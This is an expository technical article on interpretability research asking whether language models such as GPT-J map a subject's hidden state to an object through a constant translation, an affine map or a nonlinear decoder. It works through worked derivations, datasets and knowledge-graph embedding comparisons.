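# Translations, affine maps and nonlinear decoders as models of how language models represent relations

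## Background: from a subject's vector to an object's token

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. After "The capital of France is", a competent model ranks "Paris" first. Researchers who study how this happens usually split the fact into a subject (France), a relation (capital) and an object (Paris). They have a fair idea of where in the network to find a vector for the subject, and they know exactly where to find the vector that produces the object. How the network gets from the first vector to the second is still an open question.

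The network might in effect get from a country to its capital by adding a fixed vector, the same one for every country. It might instead multiply the country's vector by a matrix and add a constant, using the same matrix and constant for every country. Or the step might be nonlinear in a way that no single matrix and constant can reproduce. The answer has some practical importance, because if either of the first two descriptions is right, a person could read a fact out of the network, or change it, with a line of algebra.

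### One fact, layer by layer

The models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. A tokenizer first splits "The capital of France is" into tokens, here one per word, and a lookup table replaces each token with a vector called its embedding. The network then keeps one vector per token position and updates it at every layer. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

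A layer revises a hidden state by adding two things to it. An attention sublayer adds information gathered from other positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron), which is two matrices with a nonlinear function between them, adds something computed at that position alone. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update as

state after this layer = state after the previous layer + attention output + MLP output

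Layers only add to the vector at each position, so researchers often picture that vector as a running sum, usually called the residual stream.

Attention is the only component that moves information between positions, and in these models it does so only from earlier tokens to later ones. So the state at "France" can depend on "The capital of" but not on "is". Attention must carry whatever the network computes about France to the position of "is", where the model makes its prediction. After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at that position by the unembedding, a matrix that turns it into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. If the model answers correctly, "Paris" gets the highest score. GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter, 28-layer model behind much of the evidence on this topic, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

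The subject state, s, is the hidden state at the subject's last token in a middle layer. The output state, o, is the final-layer hidden state from which the model predicts the object's first token.

### Why the subject's last token

"France" is a single token, so there is only one position to look at. But a tokenizer may split "Pietro Mennea" into four tokens (Piet, ro, Men, nea), and then it matters which position one looks at. The evidence for using the last one comes from experiments.

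Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, on true statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right continuation is Seattle. They then added random noise to the subject's embeddings, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 statements. In further runs they kept the noise but restored one hidden state at a time from the original run. Restoring the state at the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Unsurprisingly, states close to the prediction also had a large effect. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar causal structure in GPT-J.

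To see what that vector contains, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, applied the unembedding to middle-layer states as if they were final ones and looked at which tokens scored highest. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, these include Marvel, Ultron, Avenger and Stark. They then measured how many of the top 50 tokens also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For the average of the subject's raw embeddings, the share was 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. At the subject's last token, it rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Geva and colleagues call this process enrichment, in which the early layers add many facts about the subject to its last-token state, well beyond the one the prompt is about. They focus on the last token because it is the only subject position that can draw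 on all the others. They acknowledge that the method is rough, since a middle-layer state may not encode information the same way a final one does, but this alone is unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

In the GPT models, the MLPs do most of the enriching of the subject's representation. When Geva and colleagues set ten consecutive early MLP outputs to zero in GPT-2, the share of subject-related tokens fell by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. Newer models may differ. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models and concluded that the early attention layers contribute more than the MLPs in Qwen models. Their evidence is mixed. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, cutting off the attention layer with the most concentrated effect reduced that effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for the corresponding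 MLP layer, and the case for attention relies on a blunter intervention that blanks five layers at a time. The dispute matters less here because both attention and the MLPs enrich the representation at the subject's last token, which is where s comes from.

Even after enrichment, the right answer can rank low in the subject state. Geva and colleagues examined cases where attention writes the right answer into the last position, and found that the answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject state beforehand. By that measure, the state for France may well contain "Paris", but behind hundreds of other tokens, and the later layers have to pick it out. They do so largely by attention. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer dropped by up to 60%. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*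 (2025) finds much the same route in prompts that have several right answers. Early MLPs are active at the subject, attention carries the result to the last token in the middle layers, and late MLPs are active at the last token.

### The function F and three claims about it

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, treat this selection as a function F. For a prompt c that expresses the relation and a chosen layer, F(s, c) is the output state o that the model produces when its subject state at that layer is s. To compute it, one runs the prompt up to that layer, replaces the state at "France" with s, runs the remaining layers, and reads the final state at "is". F is therefore the part of the model downstream of that one vector, not a theory of the model.

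F covers every route from s to o, including indirect ones. In a prompt like "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) finds that the correct attribute also reaches the last token through the words of the relation, and F includes this route along with direct attention from the last token to the subject. F also depends on everything in the prompt that s does not replace. In the layers before the chosen one, later positions have already picked up information about the original subject, such as France, and writing in a new s does not erase it, which complicates experiments that edit s. Word order affects whether s contains information about the relation. In "The capital of France is", s may already contain a trace of the relation because the relation comes before the subject, whereas in "Miles Davis plays the" it cannot, unless earlier text has revealed the relation.

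Each of the three descriptions is a claim about F for a single relation, across the subjects of that relation.

Under the translation model, F(s, c) ≈ s + b, where b is one constant vector for the relation. Adding b to s can approximate o because s and o have the same dimension.

In the affine model, F(s, c) ≈ Ws + b, with one matrix W and one constant b for the relation. Papers often call this "linear", although strictly a linear map has no constant term. Hernandez and colleagues estimate such a map, which they call a linear relational embedding (LRE), and obtain W from the language model's derivatives.

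On the third view F is a nonlinear decoder, which means that no single W and b will reproduce it over the relation's subjects.

Everyone agrees that F is nonlinear over all possible vectors s. The disagreement is about how F behaves in the region where the vectors of actual subjects (countries, musicians or adjectives) lie. A nonlinear function can be nearly affine over a limited region, and the affine model in effect assumes that all the subjects of a relation lie in one such region.

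### Where the three ideas come from

The translation model comes from work on word vectors, which assign each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took vectors from a small recurrent network and found that "apple" and "apples" differed by roughly the same vector as "car" and "cars". To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", they computed b − a + c and chose the word whose vector pointed most nearly in that direction. With the best vectors, this method answered almost 40% of 8,000 questions about grammatical forms correctly, where guessing would get a small fraction of a percent. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, extended the test to facts such as capital cities (France is to Paris as Germany is to Berlin). They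 excluded the question's own words from the search, so a correct answer does not show that the sum landed closer to "Berlin" than to "Germany". Applying the idea to a transformer takes a further step, because s and o are states from different depths of a network rather than entries in one table.

The idea of representing a relation as a matrix is older. Paccanaro and Hinton proposed it in *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space* (2000), and Hernandez and colleagues take the name "linear relational embedding" from the journal article that followed, *Learning distributed representations of concepts using linear relational embedding* (2001). The 2000 paper opens with the example of arithmetic on the digits 0 to 9, wrapping round after 9. If the ten digits are spaced evenly on a circle, "+3" is a rotation by 108 degrees, which takes 4, at 144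 degrees, to 7, at 252. A matrix can express this rotation, but a constant offset cannot, because the arrow from 4 to 7 points in a different direction from the arrow from 9 to 2. After training on 70 of the 90 possible sums, the method completed all 90.

Paccanaro and Hinton also tested their method on two family trees with 112 facts of the kind "Colin has aunt Jennifer". It got all 12 facts held back from training right, while earlier nonlinear networks typically made one or two errors with only four held back. Linear and nonlinear accounts of relations were thus being compared before transformers, and the linear method did rather well in this early comparison. But Paccanaro and Hinton trained the vectors and matrices together so that multiplication would give the right answers. A transformer is trained to predict the next token, which does not require it to arrange countries and capitals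 so that one matrix connects them. Finding such a matrix would therefore be a discovery about the network.

No one in particular proposed the nonlinear decoder, since it is what one would assume from the architecture. Between s and o lie many layers, each with attention weights that pass through a softmax, MLPs with a nonlinear function in the middle, and normalization steps that rescale the vectors. F is itself a nonlinear decoder that reproduces its own outputs perfectly, so calling the decoder nonlinear explains little until somebody specifies which nonlinear function it is or shows where the affine one fails.

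### Predicting an answer and computing it

A formula can predict the model's answers even if the model doesn't use that formula to compute them. Suppose that s records the capital in two places and that the later layers use only one of the copies. A formula that reads the unused copy would predict every answer correctly without describing how the model produces it.

Hernandez and colleagues have a measure for each side of this, and faithfulness is the one for prediction. For each new subject, they compute the approximation's output state from s alone and pass it through the model's own output head. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the resulting top token matches the model's. A match counts even when the model is wrong, although some later papers score against the true object instead. Agreement in half the cases is no better than chance for a relation with two possible objects,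 but would be impressive for one with hundreds.

The causality score comes from changing s. Take France, with output state o, and Germany, with output state o′. If the affine model is right, one can solve it for the change in s that ought to turn the first output into the second:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

To measure causality, researchers add Δs to the subject state for France, run the rest of the model from there, and check whether its top prediction is "Berlin". The causality score is the share of such edits that succeed. In the case of the two copies, the edit would change the copy that the later layers don't use, so the model would still produce "Paris" and the formula would fail the causality test despite passing the faithfulness test.

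A high causality score can show that many layers of GPT-J together respond to changes in s much as the formula would. It does not show that the model literally computes the formula, and no layer multiplies s by W. The score describes only the input-output behavior of F, which many different internal mechanisms could produce.

### The 47 relations

Most results on this question come from one dataset or build on it. Hernandez and colleagues assembled 47 relations with just over 11,000 subject–object pairs, and gave each relation a prompt template such as "The capital of {} is". They took six of the factual relations from Wikidata and the rest of the factual ones from Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset, and wrote the remaining categories themselves.

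| Category | Relations | Pairs | Pairs GPT-J completes correctly | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 9,696 | 4,652 | country, capital city |
| Commonsense | 8 | 374 | 219 | fruit, outside color |
| Linguistic | 6 | 806 | 507 | adjective, superlative |
| Bias | 7 | 213 | 96 | occupation, gender |

They test only on pairs that the model under study completes correctly, which is about half of the pairs for GPT-J. On these pairs, agreeing with the model is the same as agreeing with the truth, so the scores don't measure what happens when the model is wrong.

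The relations differ greatly in size. "Person, mother" has 994 pairs, while "country, capital city" has 24. Eight of those 24 go into the prompt as worked examples, and GPT-J completes 16 correctly in every trial, presumably all the rest. Each country therefore changes the score for capitals by about six percentage points. Hernandez and colleagues reduce this effect by averaging over 24 trials with different random examples, but every trial draws on the same 24 countries.

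They also score only the first token of the object. This makes no difference for "Paris", but it can for a longer answer. A tokenizer may split "Washington" so that the first token is "Wash", and any object that begins with that token would then count as a match. Scoring is most lenient when the objects are people's names, as with mothers and fathers, because a shared first name may be enough. LLaMA-13B's tokenizer splits years into single digits, so the first token of nearly every president's birth year is "1", and Hernandez and colleagues left the two relations about years out of that model's results.

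## What each model predicts, and when an affine map reduces to a translation

A translation is an affine map whose matrix W is the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged. The best affine map therefore fits any set of facts at least as well as the best translation, so a better fit doesn't by itself show that W does anything interesting. A fair comparison has to start with when the two models' predictions agree and when they differ. Derivations in this section without a cited source are the author's own.

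They treat o as the vector that the unembedding multiplies. In a real transformer, a normalization step before the unembedding divides o by a measure of its size, among other things. Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change which token scores highest, so the results about top answers still hold, though only approximately in models that add further constants to the scores afterwards.

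### When W behaves like the identity

Take two subjects of one relation, with states s₁ and s₂, and suppose that an affine map and a translation agree on both:

Ws₁ + b = s₁ + b′

Ws₂ + b = s₂ + b′

Subtracting the second line from the first removes both constants:

W(s₁ − s₂) = s₁ − s₂

So W must leave the difference between the two subjects unchanged, and the same holds for every other pair. Conversely, if W leaves all these differences unchanged, then Ws − s is the same vector for every subject, and adding that vector to b gives b′. An affine map is therefore a translation on a set of subjects exactly when W leaves the differences between those subjects unchanged.

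W can be very different from the identity and the map can still act as a translation on the subjects. In two dimensions, suppose that every subject has 3 as its second coordinate, so that s = (x, 3), and let W have rows (1, 5) and (0, 7). Then Ws = (x + 15, 21), which is s + (15, 18) for every x. The 5 and the 7 multiply only the second coordinate, which is the same for every subject, so they add only a constant. In a real relation, the differences between 24 countries span at most 23 of GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions. As long as W leaves those differences unchanged, it can do anything in the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 4,073, and the map will still be a translation on those countries.

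In practice the condition will hold only roughly. The translation closest to a given affine map agrees with it at the average subject s̄, and for any other subject it is off by (W − I)(s − s̄), where I is the identity. A relation is therefore nearly a translation if this error is small for actual subjects. Comparing W with I entry by entry could make the relation seem closer to a translation than it is, or further from one.

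With normalization, slightly more affine maps reduce to a translation. If W scales every difference by the same positive factor c, then up to a constant the output is cs + b = c(s + b/c). This is the translation s + b/c multiplied by c, so the two vectors rank the tokens in the same order.

### Differences that the tokens don't register

The model's probabilities depend on o only through differences between scores. The score for "Paris" minus the score for "Berlin" is (u_Paris − u_Berlin)·o, where u_Paris and u_Berlin are the unembedding rows for those tokens. Any component of o orthogonal to all such row differences does not affect these probabilities.

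*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of relational linearity on this fact. It requires the affine equation to hold only after both sides are projected onto a chosen subspace of the unembedding differences. For the question of which language a text is in, for example, the subspace would come from the names of languages. The input in that paper is the final-layer vector for the subject text alone, not a middle-layer state, but the same projection can be applied to the affine model used here.

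With it, the condition for a translation becomes weaker. W can change s₁ − s₂ as long as the change doesn't affect the relative scores of the relevant tokens. For 24 countries and 24 capitals, the subject differences span at most 23 dimensions, and so do the token differences. This leaves at most 23 × 23 = 529 conditions on W, which has 16.8 million entries.

This slack comes from ignoring every token that isn't a capital. Across GPT-J's whole vocabulary, the differences between unembedding rows could easily span all 4,096 dimensions, in which case any change to o alters some token's probability. Marconato and colleagues say a model meets the diversity condition if both these differences and its output states span the whole space. Faithfulness is a weaker requirement than equal probabilities because it depends only on the top token, so two maps can differ in every score and still be equally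 faithful.

### When W does nothing

At the opposite extreme from the identity, W sends every difference between subjects to zero, so o is the same for all of them and they all get the same answer. A relation can therefore be affine even when the subject has no influence on the answer. Marconato and colleagues prove that their definition of relational linearity covers this case. For example, a prompt that tells the model to reply with 42 whatever came before is trivially relationally linear, with a constant and no contribution from the subject.

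A constant prediction can still score fairly well if many subjects share an object. Hernandez and colleagues multiply their estimated W by a scale factor, beta, and test a range of values. At beta = 0 only b is left, so the prediction is the same token for every subject. Faithfulness then averages 17% across relations in GPT-J, compared with 59% at the best settings. A small nonzero W can give the same predictions as W = 0 if b favors one token so strongly that no subject's contribution changes the top prediction.

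### Why the token positions matter

The transformer architecture may seem to favor translation, because each layer adds its update to a running sum. If s and o sit at the same token position, then

o = s + (everything the later layers add at that position)

and the translation model says only that the later layers add roughly the same vector for every subject. The derivative of o with respect to s is the identity plus whatever the updates contribute, so W gets the identity for free.

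This applies when the object comes straight after the subject, as in a list that pairs "LeBron James" with "basketball" and "Roger Federer" with "tennis" and then breaks off after "Lionel Messi". It doesn't apply to "The capital of France is", where s is at "France" and o is at "is". The running sum at "is" starts from the embedding of "is", and the subject state enters it only through attention, which multiplies what it reads by learned matrices before adding it. The sum therefore contains no unmodified copy of s, and the derivative has no built-in identity term. If a translation connects s to o in this case, the network has learned it. Hernandez and colleagues use a translation as a baseline, with b set to the average of o − s over the example subjects. They test it on prompts like these, where the architecture doesn't favor a translation.

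When s and o come from the same position, a map can succeed without capturing the relation. For the relation between athletes and their sports, Hernandez and colleagues found that an affine map worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then failed abruptly. When they removed the relation's wording, so that the sport directly followed the name, faithfulness kept improving in the later layers. They suggest that late states at the subject switch from encoding the subject to predicting the next token, which is consistent with both results. But the improvement without the wording had to happen eventually, because at the final layer s and o are the same vector, so F is the identity and a translation by zero is perfect.

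### One matrix for every relation

A middle layer and the final layer may store the same information along different directions. Suppose that one fixed matrix A converts the coordinates of the middle layer into those of the final one, whatever the relation. A relation that is a translation in the final layer's coordinates then takes the form

o ≈ As + b

with its own b but the same A as every other relation. This is the shared-matrix model, and the plain translation model is the case in which A is the identity.

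For a single relation the shared-matrix model makes no claim beyond the affine one, because A could simply be that relation's W. It also adds nothing for relations whose subjects vary in unrelated directions, as countries and adjectives might. One can always build an A that agrees with one matrix on the differences between countries and with another on the differences between adjectives. The model becomes a real constraint when relations have subjects in common. For France and Germany it implies

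o_capital(France) − o_capital(Germany) = o_language(France) − o_language(Germany)

because both sides equal A(s_France − s_Germany). Whatever separates the two countries in the output has to be the same vector, whether the question is about capitals or languages.

Under the shared-matrix model, the score of a token y is u_y·As + u_y·b, where the first term depends on the subject and the second on the relation. The capital relation can add more to the score of every capital city than to that of any language, but it adds the same amount to "Paris" for every subject. The subject term for France must therefore already favor "Paris" over the other capitals, by enough to outweigh any differences in what the relation adds to each, while the relation term raises capitals as a group. This would fit the account in the previous section, in which the subject state contains the answer but ranks it behind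 hundreds of other tokens.

### The letters of "on" and "no"

That division of labor breaks down when two relations need opposite answers from the same two subjects. Consider the first and last letters of the words "on" and "no", an example constructed for this purpose. Let p be the amount that "on" contributes to the lead of the letter "o" over the letter "n", and let q be the amount that "no" contributes. Let x and y be the contributions of the first-letter and last-letter relations. Getting all four answers right requires:

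| Question | Answer | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| First letter of "on" | o | p + x > 0 |
| Last letter of "on" | n | p + y < 0 |
| First letter of "no" | n | q + x < 0 |
| Last letter of "no" | o | q + y > 0 |

Adding the first and last requirements gives p + q + x + y > 0. Adding the middle two gives p + q + x + y < 0. These can't both be true, so no shared matrix with relation constants can get all four answers right, in any number of dimensions and with any unembedding.

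Getting three out of four right is possible. With p = 1, q = −1, x = 0 and y = 2, the leads are 1, 3, −1 and 1, and only the last letter of "on" is wrong.

Relation-specific matrices solve the problem in a single dimension. Let the state be 1 for "on" and −1 for "no", and let a positive output mean "o" and a negative one "n". Multiplying the state by 1 for the first-letter relation and by −1 for the last-letter relation gives all four correct answers without adding a constant.

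The proof does not depend on As being linear in s. If any nonlinear function of the subject replaced As, p and q would still be two numbers and the same contradiction would follow. The contradiction comes from assuming that subject and relation make separate contributions that add up, so a failure of the shared-matrix model on such cases wouldn't be evidence for a nonlinear decoder.

The proof assumes that "on" has the same state under both relations, which may not hold if the prompt names the relation first. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, but Hernandez and colleagues found that affine maps they had estimated from prompts with worked examples did about as well on states taken from prompts containing only the subject. So, at least for those maps, s didn't need to contain information about the relation.

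The dataset includes both letter relations, with 241 words each. GPT-J is poorly suited to testing for the contradiction because it completes about 224 of the first letters correctly but only about 28 of the last letters, which leaves few words to test on. LLaMA-13B completes about 233 of the first letters and 188 of the last letters correctly. A later section examines the evidence on whether the matrices of different relations resemble each other.

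Rewording a question can also change the coordinates of the answer. For example, a prompt can ask whether a text is in English and expect "yes" or "no", or offer the same choice as options A and B. Marconato and colleagues count two wordings as paraphrases if, for every subject, the log-odds between answers under one are proportional to the log-odds between the matching answers under the other. They show that, under some conditions on the subspaces involved, an invertible linear map connects the relevant parts of the two output states. So a relation that is affine under one wording is also affine under the other, but a translation may become an affine map that isn't a translation, because the map between the wordings need not be the identity. This is a reason to define simple relations as affine maps rather than translations, even if some relations are translations under some prompts.

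### Symmetric, inverse, many-to-one and composed relations

Much of this algebra appeared earlier in work on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts stored as subject, relation and object. An embedding method gives each entity a vector and predicts missing facts by checking which vectors fit together. *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013) proposed TransE, which represents each relation as a translation, so that subject + relation ≈ object. *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses rotations instead. Its entities are vectors of complex numbers, and a relation rotates each coordinate by its own fixed angle.

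TransE and RotatE are both special cases of the affine map. TransE sets W to the identity. RotatE sets b to zero and makes W a collection of rotations in separate planes, much like the circle of digits that Paccanaro and Hinton used for addition. Four common patterns among relations require different conditions on these maps. Here r is a TransE vector, and W and b define a general affine map. The TransE and RotatE conditions for symmetric, inverse and composed relations follow Sun and colleagues' analysis, and the other conditions come from direct calculation.

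| Pattern | TransE | RotatE | General affine map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric (spouse) | r = 0 | every angle is 0 or 180 degrees | W reverses the difference between the partners |
| Inverse (capital of, has capital) | r₂ = −r₁ | opposite angles | W₂ = W₁⁻¹, b₂ = −W₁⁻¹b₁ |
| Many-to-one (country, language) | subjects with the same object coincide | subjects with the same object coincide | W sends the difference between such subjects to zero |
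| Composed (mother, then father) | r₃ = r₁ + r₂ | angles add | W₃ = W₂W₁, b₃ = W₂b₁ + b₂ |

Translations have trouble representing symmetric relations. *Knowledge Graph Embedding Bi-Vector Models for Symmetric Relation* (2019) uses marriage to show that the translation r would have to equal both the object minus the subject and the subject minus the object. Only the zero vector satisfies both conditions, and Sun and colleagues point out that a zero translation pushes the vectors for married people together. A 180-degree rotation avoids this because applying it twice returns a vector to its starting point. In a RotatE model that Sun and colleagues trained on facts about English words, the angles for the relation "similar to" settled at 0 or 180 degrees.

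This contradiction doesn't carry over directly to a transformer. TransE uses one vector for each entity, whether it is the subject or the object. In a transformer, the state for "hot" as a subject and the output state that produces "hot" come from different layers, so "the opposite of hot is cold" and "the opposite of cold is hot" could both be translations by the same nonzero b. But a contradiction arises again if the model can also repeat a word. The opposite relation maps "hot" to "cold" and "cold" to "hot", while repetition maps each word to itself. The two relations swap their answers on the same two subjects, as with "on" and "no", so neither translations nor a shared matrix can handle both if the subject states stay the same. Antonyms are one of the 47 relations in the dataset, and language models can repeat words.

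Graph embeddings and transformers also differ on inverse relations. In a graph embedding, changing the sign of the vector for "has capital" gives the vector for "capital of". In a transformer, the map from the state for France to an output for "Paris" does not constrain the map from the state for Paris to an output for "France", unless a further assumption connects the final-layer vectors to the middle-layer ones.

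Many-to-one relations matter more for language models, because the largest relations in the dataset are many-to-one. Its 947 landmarks, for example, lie on a handful of continents. TransE and RotatE cannot represent such relations if their equations must hold exactly. In TransE, if Germany + r and Austria + r both equal the vector for German, then Germany and Austria have the same vector. *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists many-to-one relations, along with one-to-many and many-to-many relations, among the cases where TransE has trouble. A general matrix W can map two different subjects to the same vector by sending their difference to zero.

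However, a language model only needs "German" to score highest for both countries, and a translation can achieve this even if the two output states differ. Every other difference between Germany and Austria, such as their capitals and sizes, passes unchanged into o and must not disturb the ranking. The results in *RotatE* suggest that this can work well enough. Sun and colleagues trained TransE with their improved method and tested it on FB15k, a set of facts about 14,951 entities. For many-to-one relations, it placed the right object among the top ten candidates 96.4% of the time, against 96.1% for RotatE. In the other direction, from the shared object back to one of its many subjects, TransE's score was only 56.7%. These results overstate how well both methods work, since about 81% of the test facts in FB15k can be inferred from a directly linked training fact. But they show that a formula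 can rank answers well even when it is wrong as an equation.

Differences in training also complicate the overall comparison between TransE and RotatE. On FB15k, RotatE scored 0.797 in mean reciprocal rank (the average of one over the rank of the right answer), while previously published results put TransE at 0.463. TransE reached 0.735 with the improved training, so most of the gap came from training rather than from modeling relations as translations. On FB15k-237, which removes the inverse relations, TransE scored 0.332 and RotatE 0.338. Symmetric relations probably still lowered TransE's score on word relations. On a dataset where many relations are symmetric, TransE with the improved training scored 0.223 and RotatE 0.476, but this TransE model had only 50 dimensions, so its size may explain part of the difference.

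General matrices can represent compositions of relations that depend on order, which TransE and RotatE cannot. *Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2022) gives the example that my mother's father is my grandfather and, like Sun and colleagues, credits TransE with capturing this pattern. TransE adds the vectors for "mother" and "father", but the sum is the same in either order, so it would have to predict the same person for my mother's father and my father's mother. RotatE has the same defect because it adds angles. With general matrices, W₂W₁ and W₁W₂ can differ, so the model can predict two different people. As with inverses, though, a transformer has to turn the first relation's output state into something it can use as a subject state before it can apply the second relation, and a prompt about a grandfather may not go through that intermediate step at all.

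### Parallelograms

The models can also be told apart by the geometry of the states. Under a translation, any two subjects satisfy

o₁ − o₂ = s₁ − s₂

so the two subject states and the two output states form a parallelogram. The differences must match in both length and direction (or only in direction, if one lets normalization remove the scale). Two subjects are enough to refute the model.

The affine model gives

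o₁ − o₂ = W(s₁ − s₂)

and for one pair this rules out almost nothing, since some matrix will carry any nonzero vector to any other. It starts to make predictions when the subject differences are related to each other. If s₁ − s₂ = s₃ − s₄, then o₁ − o₂ must equal o₃ − o₄. More generally, if one subject's state is a weighted average of several others, its output state must be the same weighted average of theirs. Affine maps thus take parallelograms to parallelograms but are free to stretch, shear and flatten them.

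### Convex regions and the colors of a chessboard

Both models also restrict which subjects can share an answer. The answer is "Paris" wherever "Paris" scores at least as high as every other candidate. Under an affine map, the score of "Paris" minus that of any other candidate is an affine function of s, so it is nonnegative on one side of a flat boundary. The region where the answer is "Paris" is the intersection of these half-spaces, one for each other candidate, so it is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

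So if the model answers "German" for both Germany and Austria, and F is affine, then every blend of the two states should also produce "German". One could test this by writing blended states into the model. If a blend produced a different answer, F would not be affine along the line between the two states. However, that line may pass through states that no real subject produces, which the affine model doesn't cover. A nonlinear decoder's regions can also be convex, but they don't have to be. For example, it could assign "German" to two separate regions with "French" in between.

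Exclusive-or is the standard case in which convex regions cannot separate the two classes. The color of a chessboard square is an example. If we number files a and b as 0 and 1, and ranks 1 and 2 as 0 and 1, then a square is light if exactly one of its coordinates is 1.

| Square | State | Color |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | (0, 0) | dark |
| b1 | (1, 0) | light |
| a2 | (0, 1) | light |
| b2 | (1, 1) | dark |

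Suppose that a model's states for these squares look like this. For an affine map, the lead of "light" over "dark" is an affine function m of the state. The coordinates of a1 and b2 add up to (1, 1), and so do those of b1 and a2. It follows that

m(a1) + m(b2) = m(b1) + m(a2)

The left side should be negative because both its squares are dark, and the right side should be positive because both its squares are light. No W and b can achieve this. The point (0.5, 0.5) lies halfway between the two dark squares and halfway between the two light ones, so convexity would require it to be both colors.

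An affine map that gets three of the squares right gets the fourth wrong by a wide margin. If the leads for a1, b1 and a2 are −1, 1 and 1, then the lead for b2 is 1 + 1 − (−1) = 3. The map therefore predicts "light" for b2, a dark square, with more confidence than for b1 or a2, which are light.

A nonlinear decoder can solve the problem with the formula x + y − 2xy − 0.5, where x is the file and y is the rank. The result is positive for light squares and negative for dark ones. The nonlinear part is the product xy, and the final answer is the same wherever the network computes it. If the early layers had written xy into the state as a third coordinate, the remaining step would be affine, with weights 1, 1 and −2 and a constant of −0.5. So whether the color of a square is a linear relation depends on the layer from which s comes and on how much the network has computed by then.

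### Why a perfect fit proves nothing

The third coordinate also made the four states affinely independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted combination of the others with weights that sum to 1 (the weights may be negative). An affine map can therefore assign any colors to the four squares.

The same holds in general. In d dimensions, take any d + 1 affinely independent subjects s₀, …, s_d, and any outputs o₀, …, o_d. Put the differences s₁ − s₀, …, s_d − s₀ into a square matrix S as its columns, and the corresponding output differences into a matrix O. Affine independence means that S has an inverse. Then

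W = OS⁻¹ and b = o₀ − Ws₀

give an affine map that fits every pair exactly. With fewer subjects an exact fit is still possible, and infinitely many matrices provide it.

For GPT-J, d is 4,096, so an affine map can fit up to 4,097 subjects without error if their states are affinely independent, as vectors in so many dimensions easily can be. In that case, an affine map fitted to all 994 pairs of people and their mothers would reproduce every output. It would also do so if the mothers were first shuffled at random, so a perfect score on the pairs used for fitting is no evidence of how the model represents motherhood.

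The number of parameters makes the same point:

| Model | One relation | 47 relations |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 4,096 | 192,512 |
| Shared matrix | about 16.8 million | about 17 million |
| Separate affine maps | about 16.8 million | about 789 million |

A translation has d parameters and an affine map has d² + d. One subject–object pair determines a translation, so every further pair tests it. Separate affine maps for all 47 relations would need about an eighth as many parameters as GPT-J has.

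The count of 4,097 overstates the freedom of an affine map if the subjects occupy only a small part of the space. If the states for countries varied in just five dimensions, six countries could fix everything that W does to countries, and the seventh would be a test. If the states only nearly fit in those dimensions, the map could still use the others, but it might need very large weights. In the chessboard example, if the third coordinate of b2 were 0.01 instead of 1, an affine map could still fit all four colors, but the weight on that coordinate would have to be −200. An error of 0.01 in that coordinate would then shift the lead by 2, enough to reverse any of the answers. Such a map would probably do badly on anything it wasn't fitted to.

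The minimum test is therefore prediction for subjects left out of the estimate. Those predictions depend on how W is estimated. A regression on eight countries constrains W's effect on at most seven independent differences between them and leaves W undetermined in the other 4,089 dimensions. The language model's derivatives at a single country give all 16.8 million entries of the matrix.

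## Estimating the affine map from the model's derivatives

Hernandez and colleagues estimate the affine map from the language model's derivatives. This is the best-known method, and it can go wrong in ways that a regression does not.

### From one country to one map

Start with France, whose subject state is s₀. The first-order Taylor expansion of F approximates it near s₀ by its value there plus a term proportional to the distance moved:

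F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + J(s − s₀)

J is the Jacobian at s₀. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the output state changes as coordinate j of the subject state changes, with the prompt and everything else held fixed. Multiplying out gives an affine map:

F(s, c) ≈ Js + b₀, where b₀ = F(s₀, c) − Js₀

At France the map is exact, because the two Js₀ terms cancel. It will be nearly exact for states close enough to s₀, but we can't tell from the expansion whether Germany is close enough. Xia and Kalita (2025) point out in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* that the expansion assumes only that F is differentiable. The same expansion could be made for a relation that is far from affine.

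The assumption that the relation is affine comes in when one map has to serve all subjects. If F were exactly affine over countries, the Jacobian at France would equal the Jacobian at Germany. In a real network the two differ, and so do the constants. Hernandez and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation at n = 8 subjects and average the results:

W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of [F(sᵢ, cᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ]

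Each of the eight local maps is exact at its own subject, but the average need not be exact at any of them.

The prompt cᵢ also changes from one subject to the next. Each of the eight subjects is preceded by the other seven as worked examples, so the prompt for France first gives seven other countries with their capitals and then breaks off at "The capital of France is". The examples make the model more likely to answer with the capital than with another plausible continuation. The correct objects enter the estimate only through these examples. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses the same estimator with five worked examples per prompt, and finds that subjects for which the model gives the wrong answer work as well for estimating the map as subjects it gets right. This is plausible because a derivative measures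 how the output responds to the subject, whether or not the top token is correct.

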